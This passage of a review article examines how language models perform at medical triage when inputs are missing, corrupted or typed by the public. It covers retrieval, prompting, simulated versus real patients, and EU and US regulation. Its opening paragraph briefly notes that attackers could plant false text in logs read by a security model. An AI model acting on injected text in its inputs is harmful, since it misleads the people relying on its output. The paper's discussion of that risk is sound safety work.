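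The experiment covers one attack scenario from one dataset, so the 100 runs show how consistent each model is on the same logs, not how it would handle other attacks. The instructions also listed repeated login failures as something to look for, and this attacker had left those behind. Eilertsen and colleagues describe the work as a proof of concept and say it needs testing on more varied attacks and real alerts. They also warn that attackers could manipulate the language model. Since an attacker may be able to write text into the logs, gathering more evidence can also bring in more false information.

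### Looking up guidelines and similar patients

Retrieval gives a model relevant documents along with the case. *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* (Wong and Wong, 2026) tested it on 236 real triage notes from a Hong Kong hospital. The system uses the language model DeepSeek-V3 to select up to two sections of the local triage guidelines, and retrieves similar cases from a database of 3,000 past visits. The model makes three separate recommendations, one each from the patient's own risk, the guidelines and the past cases, then reconciles them.

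Retrieval raised agreement with experienced nurses, measured by quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), from 0.801 to 0.902, and accuracy from 54% to 80%. Retrieved guidelines helped most with the most critical patients, while retrieved past cases helped most with patients at the middle triage levels. Retrieval also improved results in single runs with Claude 3.7 and GPT-4o. But past cases show the model how nurses at that hospital use the scale, so part of the gain may not carry over to other hospitals.

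When the five levels were grouped into immediate, urgent and non-urgent, over-triage fell from 28.8% without retrieval to 12.7% with it. The number of under-triaged patients barely changed, but the model put four urgent patients in the non-urgent group without retrieval, and three of the 46 immediate patients in the urgent group with it. At this hospital, that last mistake could mean a wait of about half an hour for someone who needs treatment at once. The system also takes about a minute per patient.

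Wong and Wong didn't alter the notes, so their results show that retrieval improves decisions on ordinary records, but not whether it protects against false ones. As with KATE, a wrong complaint could bring up the wrong past patients and reinforce the error. How guidelines are used also matters. Lee and colleagues found that showing GPT-4o similar past patients improved its triage of American records, but giving it detailed guidelines for step-by-step reasoning made its triage worse. Their records, triage scale and model all differed from those in Wong and Wong's main test, so the two results don't contradict each other.

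### Labels, checks and training

Marking a value as missing is easy, but it helps only if the system uses the mark, as Vera Zúñiga's program did. In Kobayashi and colleagues' experiment, the words "Not measured" made almost no difference on average without an explanation of the gaps.

A plausibility check rejects readings that can't be right, such as the negative blood pressures in Wu and colleagues' pilot. But a range check won't catch the error if a medic counts 28 breaths a minute instead of 34, because both rates are possible. Comparing a reading with earlier ones or with a second sensor might catch it, but could also reject a correct reading that shows the patient is getting worse.

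Developers can also train a model on records with deleted or altered values, so that it learns to handle them. The deletions have to resemble real gaps. In the earlier example of 100 patients, 5 of the 14 with no recorded breathing rate were critically ill, or 36%. If the developer deletes rates at random instead, only about 10% of the patients with gaps will be critically ill, and the model will learn not to treat a missing rate as a warning sign. Developers have to test the trained model on records with real gaps to find out whether the training makes triage safer.

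### Do reasoning and better instructions help?

In *CARE-Bench*, ten of the 11 models scored higher when given short instructions to be brief, safe and action-oriented. But some made fewer errors of one kind and more of another, which the overall score doesn't show. GPT-5.5's failures to recommend professional care fell from 23.3% to 5.5% of the cases that needed it, while its unnecessary recommendations rose from 43.1% to 56.9% of the others. Claude Haiku 4.5 made one of the two largest overall gains. Its unnecessary recommendations fell from 61.8% to 35.0%, but the share of urgent cases it missed rose from 15.7% to 23.5%.

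*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* describes a longer instruction that tells the model to reason like a frontline clinician and to separate how serious a condition is from how soon someone must see the patient. With this instruction, GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 reached 90.0% and 88.3% accuracy, the highest in the study, compared with 86.7% and 85.8% at best without it. Each gain is about two cases out of 60, and the researchers ran this test only once.

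Extended thinking didn't add to the instruction's benefit. With the same instruction, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 81.7% with extended thinking and 86.7% without it, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 83.3% with it and 85.0% without. Most of the difference came from over-triage of patients described only by their symptoms. The gaps amount to only one to three cases, but they fit with Srirag and colleagues' finding that reasoning modes and other prompting strategies mostly failed to improve triage from conversations.

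The results for instructions differ partly because the models started with different amounts of instruction. The models in *CARE-Bench* began with none, so even a few words could convey that the patient needed a clear next step. Srirag and colleagues had already given their models the ESI rules, and asking them for more reasoning added no new facts about the patient.

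## Do the test results predict performance in real use?

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system under-triages 40% of critically ill patients when their breathing rate is missing and 5% when it is present. In a hospital where the rate is missing for 3% of these patients, the system will under-triage about 6% of them. At a disaster scene where the rate is missing for 60%, the system will under-triage 26%.

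The general formula is

share of decisions that are wrong = Σ P(c) × P(e | c) × P(w | c, e)

where c is a kind of patient, e is a perception error (or none), w is a wrong decision, and the sum runs over every combination of patient and error. An ablation or fuzzing test estimates only the last factor, so the other two have to come from the field.

The people around the system also affect the result. If medics at the disaster scene notice half of the blanks and count the breaths themselves, under-triage falls from 26% to 15.5%. If they trust the system so much that they count less often, under-triage rises. A test result therefore predicts performance in real use only if the errors are realistic and occur in realistic proportions, the cases resemble real patients, and the people who supply the information and act on the advice behave as they will in practice.

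### When members of the public do the typing

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured how much those people matter. They recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each up to two of ten written scenarios about someone who falls ill in everyday life. Participants chose one of five levels of care, from self-care to an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the correct level for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

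The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. People in the control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 answers between August and October 2024. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

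| Measure | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one afterwards | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the correct level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chooses it afterwards | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

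The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a condition correctly compared with the people who had a model, and did about equally well at choosing the level of care. Participants in every group tended to choose too low a level.

The largest gap is in naming conditions, where the average fell from 94.9% to under 34.5%. For the triage decision itself, the average fell from 56.3% to under 44.2%, and chance could explain the fall for Llama 3. Scoring may account for part of the gap in naming conditions. An answer counted as correct if it included at least one condition on the doctors' list. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, so a model that listed five would have had many more chances to be right.

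Information was lost both when participants described the scenario to the model and when they used its replies. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, 26 points less often than when they had the whole scenario. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations. In 16 of them, the participant began by giving only part of the necessary information, and in 9 of those 16, the participant never mentioned any further symptoms. Participants listed a relevant condition in their answers at least 34 points less often than the models mentioned one. Of the conditions that the models suggested, 34.0% were correct, compared with 38.7% of those that participants then listed. Participants were therefore hardly better at picking the right suggestions than if they had chosen at random.

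Deleting details by script imitates only the loss of information on its way to the model, and does so imperfectly because people leave things out for reasons. One participant who asked "Could this be related to stress?" had already settled on a possible explanation, and the question invited an answer about stress. Another seems to have withheld a fact to check whether the model's suggestions fitted it. Deleting sentences at random won't reproduce either behaviour.

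The loss of information between the models' replies and the users' final answers also changed the ranking of the models. Command R+ was the worst of the three at naming conditions when working alone and the best at mentioning them in conversation, yet its users named the fewest relevant conditions. Some of these differences are small enough to be due to chance, but a developer who picked a model by its solo score could not have been sure of picking the best one for users.

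### Simulated patients and real ones

Many testers use a language model to play the patient, which is much cheaper than recruiting people. Bean and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4o as the patient in 300 conversations. The simulated patients chose the correct level of care 57.3% of the time, much more often than the human participants did.

The simulated patients' results also varied far too little. The researchers ran each of the 30 combinations of model and scenario ten times, and in 26 of them the simulated patients were either right every time or wrong every time, so running ten gave little more information than running one. A scenario that scored 10 points higher than another with simulated patients scored only about 2 or 3 points higher with people. For naming conditions, the two sets of scores were unrelated. These estimates are rough because there were only ten scenarios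 per model, but they are a reason for caution about the simulated interviews and triage conversations described earlier.

Medical licensing exam questions predicted performance in real use no better. The models sometimes scored above 80% on exam questions about a condition for which their users scored below 20%.

The study also differs from real use. Participants earned £2.25 and weren't ill. A real patient has a stronger reason to describe everything, but may be frightened and has to notice symptoms that these participants could read on a page. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions, but Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether such improvements would benefit users.

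Sumant Ranji, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, concludes in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* that patients should not currently use public language models for triage advice. Ranji argues that the models do well with a standard case presentation but become unreliable when the information is incomplete or unstructured. In this study, that was true of naming conditions. But the models chose the wrong level of care for 44% of complete scenarios, so missing information explains only some of their triage errors.

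### What completed records hide

Hospital records describe real patients, but a trained person has already decided what to ask and record. Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026), in *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, gave seven models the triage information for 39,375 patients at a university hospital in Thessaloniki, Greece. They compared the models' ESI levels with those that 25 physicians had assigned at the time. DeepSeek v3.1 agreed best with the physicians, with a QWK of 0.467, followed by Gemini 2.5 at 0.465. GPT-5 in Instant mode was last at 0.176. According to the abstract, Claude Sonnet 4 matched DeepSeek, but its QWK in the results table is 0.402, and a direct comparison on the same patients supports the table's figure.

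Each of the seven models chose, on average, more urgent levels than the physicians did. The study can't show whose levels were better, because the researchers didn't follow the patients up. The physicians also had more information, since they could see the patients and the models had only what the physicians recorded. If a man is grey and sweating but his record says only "chest discomfort", the model lacks the information behind the physician's decision.

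Claude's choice of department fits this explanation. It identified patients for the eye clinic well, with an F1 score of 0.87, but those for the shock room poorly, with a score of 0.19. Nedos and colleagues suggest that the records often lacked the signs of severity that the shock room decision depends on. The prompt also named the departments without explaining the hospital's rules for using them, which may have hurt the models' performance.

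In these records, vital signs were missing mainly for patients who clearly weren't very ill. A missing value was therefore a weak sign that the patient was well, whereas for a casualty under rubble it would suggest the opposite. A tester who deleted vital signs from the sickest patients' records would find failures that seldom occur in Thessaloniki. Good results in Thessaloniki would also be a poor guide to performance at a hospital where the sickest patients' records are missing the most information.

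The scores also leave out patients for whom a model gave an unusable answer, such as the name of a clinic that doesn't exist. In a working emergency department, a nurse would have to triage these patients without the model's help. DeepSeek gave the most unusable answers, for 9.6% of all patients. It matched the physicians' triage level for 59.4% of the rest, which drops to about 54% of all patients if unusable answers count as wrong.

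Some researchers remove incomplete records before testing a model. In *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Emergency Triage Using Synthetic Clinical Dialogues*, Albalawi, Alotaibi and colleagues (2026) excluded 35,900 of 425,087 emergency visits, about 8%, because vital signs or other triage information were missing. They then had GPT-4.1 write a conversation between nurse and patient for each of 1,000 remaining cases, and gave GPT-5.2 the record with or without the conversation. Under-triage was 79.7% lower when the conversation was included.

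That gain probably comes more from how the conversations were made than from the value of talking to patients. GPT-4.1 received the correct ESI level along with each record, and its instructions described how patients at each level should behave. Level 1 patients might be unconscious, with a bystander answering for them, and level 5 patients mostly wanted reassurance. GPT-4.1 was told not to state the level, but GPT-5.2 could still work it out from the patient's behaviour. Real patients don't adjust their manner to their triage level, and some seriously ill ones sound calm.

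### The argument for withholding information by design

In July 2026, *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* argued that nobody has yet shown autonomous triage by language models to be safe, because most tests use complete histories or exclude the hardest patients. Eight of its 13 authors are affiliated with the company Atman Labs, and the essay declares no conflict of interest.

Two of its examples show how the exclusions work. A trial of AMIE, a conversational diagnostic system, included 100 urgent care patients after clinic staff had removed anyone who needed emergency care. In a study of an autonomous primary care system, the system's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 96.3% of the 1,094 encounters where the system's confidence passed a threshold, and in 87.0% of the rest.

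The essay's central claim is that a triage system should become more cautious when a fact is missing, and that current models don't. Its main evidence is Auger and Scott's test of 1,000 simulated headache consultations. When the history was cut from complete to 20%, the share of cases in which a model's output indicated that it couldn't yet decide rose only from 5.2% to 13.8%, and the range of diagnoses didn't widen.

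The essay sets three requirements for a test that could justify autonomous triage:

1. Withhold information by design. The tester creates patients whose histories are incomplete to varying, controlled degrees, and knows the diagnosis and the right level of care while the system does not.
2. Score safe behaviour. The score should cover missed emergencies, justified answers of "I don't know", the number of turns before the patient reaches a safe recommendation, and resistance to a patient who plays down the symptoms. It should give a missed emergency more weight than a false alarm but still penalise false alarms, so that a system can't succeed by sending everyone to hospital.
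3. Validate the simulator. Clinicians should be unable to tell its transcripts from real ones, dangerous and unusual cases should be as common and varied as they are in reality, and scores on the simulator should predict results with real patients.

Ablation meets the first requirement almost by definition, and a harm-weighted cost largely meets the second. The third is much harder to meet. Bean and colleagues' simulated patients failed its last part, and the headache test also relied on synthetic transcripts. By the essay's own standard, its main evidence justifies further investigation but doesn't measure how often models would miss a dangerous headache in practice.

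### Could artificial tests exaggerate the danger?

A tester can delete a fact that almost every real patient would mention. In the essay's opening example, a woman with a bleed around the brain reports only a headache that began the day before, and leaves out that it was the worst of her life and peaked within seconds. Some patients are that terse, but if most aren't, a test in which every patient omits the decisive details will show far more missed emergencies than would occur in a clinic.

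Many tests also give the system no chance to recover, because they end after one message or accept only a single letter as an answer. The dispute over ChatGPT Health showed how much the answer format alone can change the results. With real people, a system that interviews the patient can do well. The essay cites *SymptomAI*, a randomised study by Breda and colleagues with 13,917 participants. Systems that completed a structured interview before answering produced better lists of possible diagnoses than either systems that let the user lead or clinicians who read the same conversations. This is the best evidence in the essay against the essay's pessimistic view, although the study covered the diagnosis of everyday illness, not how to judge the urgency of rare emergencies.

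Another objection is that tests usually compare a system with the correct answer, which a patient without a chatbot doesn't have either. In Bean and colleagues' experiment, people with a search engine chose the right level of care no more often than people with a language model. A system could therefore have a high error rate in a test and still leave patients no worse off than they are now. This objection doesn't apply to a system that replaces a triage nurse, which should be compared with the nurse.

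Wrong advice also doesn't always injure anyone. In a study of 16 primary care clinics in Kenya, also cited in the essay, a language model gave clinicians actively harmful recommendations in 7.8% of encounters. The clinicians were supposed to catch these errors, but they followed 59% of the harmful recommendations at least in part, which is about 4.6% of all encounters. Follow-up found no resulting harm to patients, but most primary care patients aren't in danger, so a mistake has fewer chances to hurt them than it would in an emergency department.

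These objections are stronger against using a test score to forecast injuries than against using a test to find faults. A system that ignores a missing breathing rate in a realistic scenario has a fault, whether it affects one patient in 50 or one in 5,000. But artificial tests can also understate the danger, as those with simulated patients did. To find out which way a particular test errs, researchers have to run the same systems through the test and a trial with real patients, and check whether the same systems do badly in both.

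### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies "emergency healthcare patient triage systems" as high-risk. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate and robust, and as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, including those caused by interaction with people. Article 9 requires developers to test these systems against measures and thresholds that they set beforehand and that suit the system's purpose.

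A missing pulse reading or a patient who plays down chest pain seems to be the kind of problem Article 15 describes. But the Act doesn't mention ablation or fuzzing, or say how much missing information a system must tolerate. Technical standards are supposed to supply that detail, but they are late. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, gives this delay as one reason for the changes.

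The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they will now apply to the listed high-risk uses from 2 December 2027, and to AI in products already covered by EU safety law from 2 August 2028. The later date covers AI in medical devices, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus* (2026). Triage software can fall into both groups, in which case the amending regulation requires the developer to follow the assessment procedure for medical devices. The regulation also lets the European Commission limit the Act's requirements where device law already gives equivalent protection, so the robustness rules for this software could still change.

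The amending regulation also makes it easier to gather evidence that simulated patients can't provide. It extends the Act's provisions for real-world testing to high-risk AI in medical devices, subject to safeguards and other laws on such tests.

The Act doesn't apply to systems made exclusively for military use, so its high-risk rules wouldn't cover systems made only for battlefield triage. The rules also may not cover a general chatbot, even if people ask it whether to go to hospital, because the high-risk category depends on a system's intended use.

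In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device, but only if it advises health professionals who can check the basis for its recommendations. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026, but the exemption still doesn't cover software that advises patients directly. Whether such software counts as a device depends on its intended use, as in Europe. The FDA's 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices recommends validation on data that represent the intended patients. Its 2016 guidance on human factors recommends tests with representative users, which is closer to what Bean and colleagues did. FDA guidance isn't binding, and neither the AI Act nor the US statute explicitly requires developers to remove or corrupt information in a triage scenario and report the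 results.
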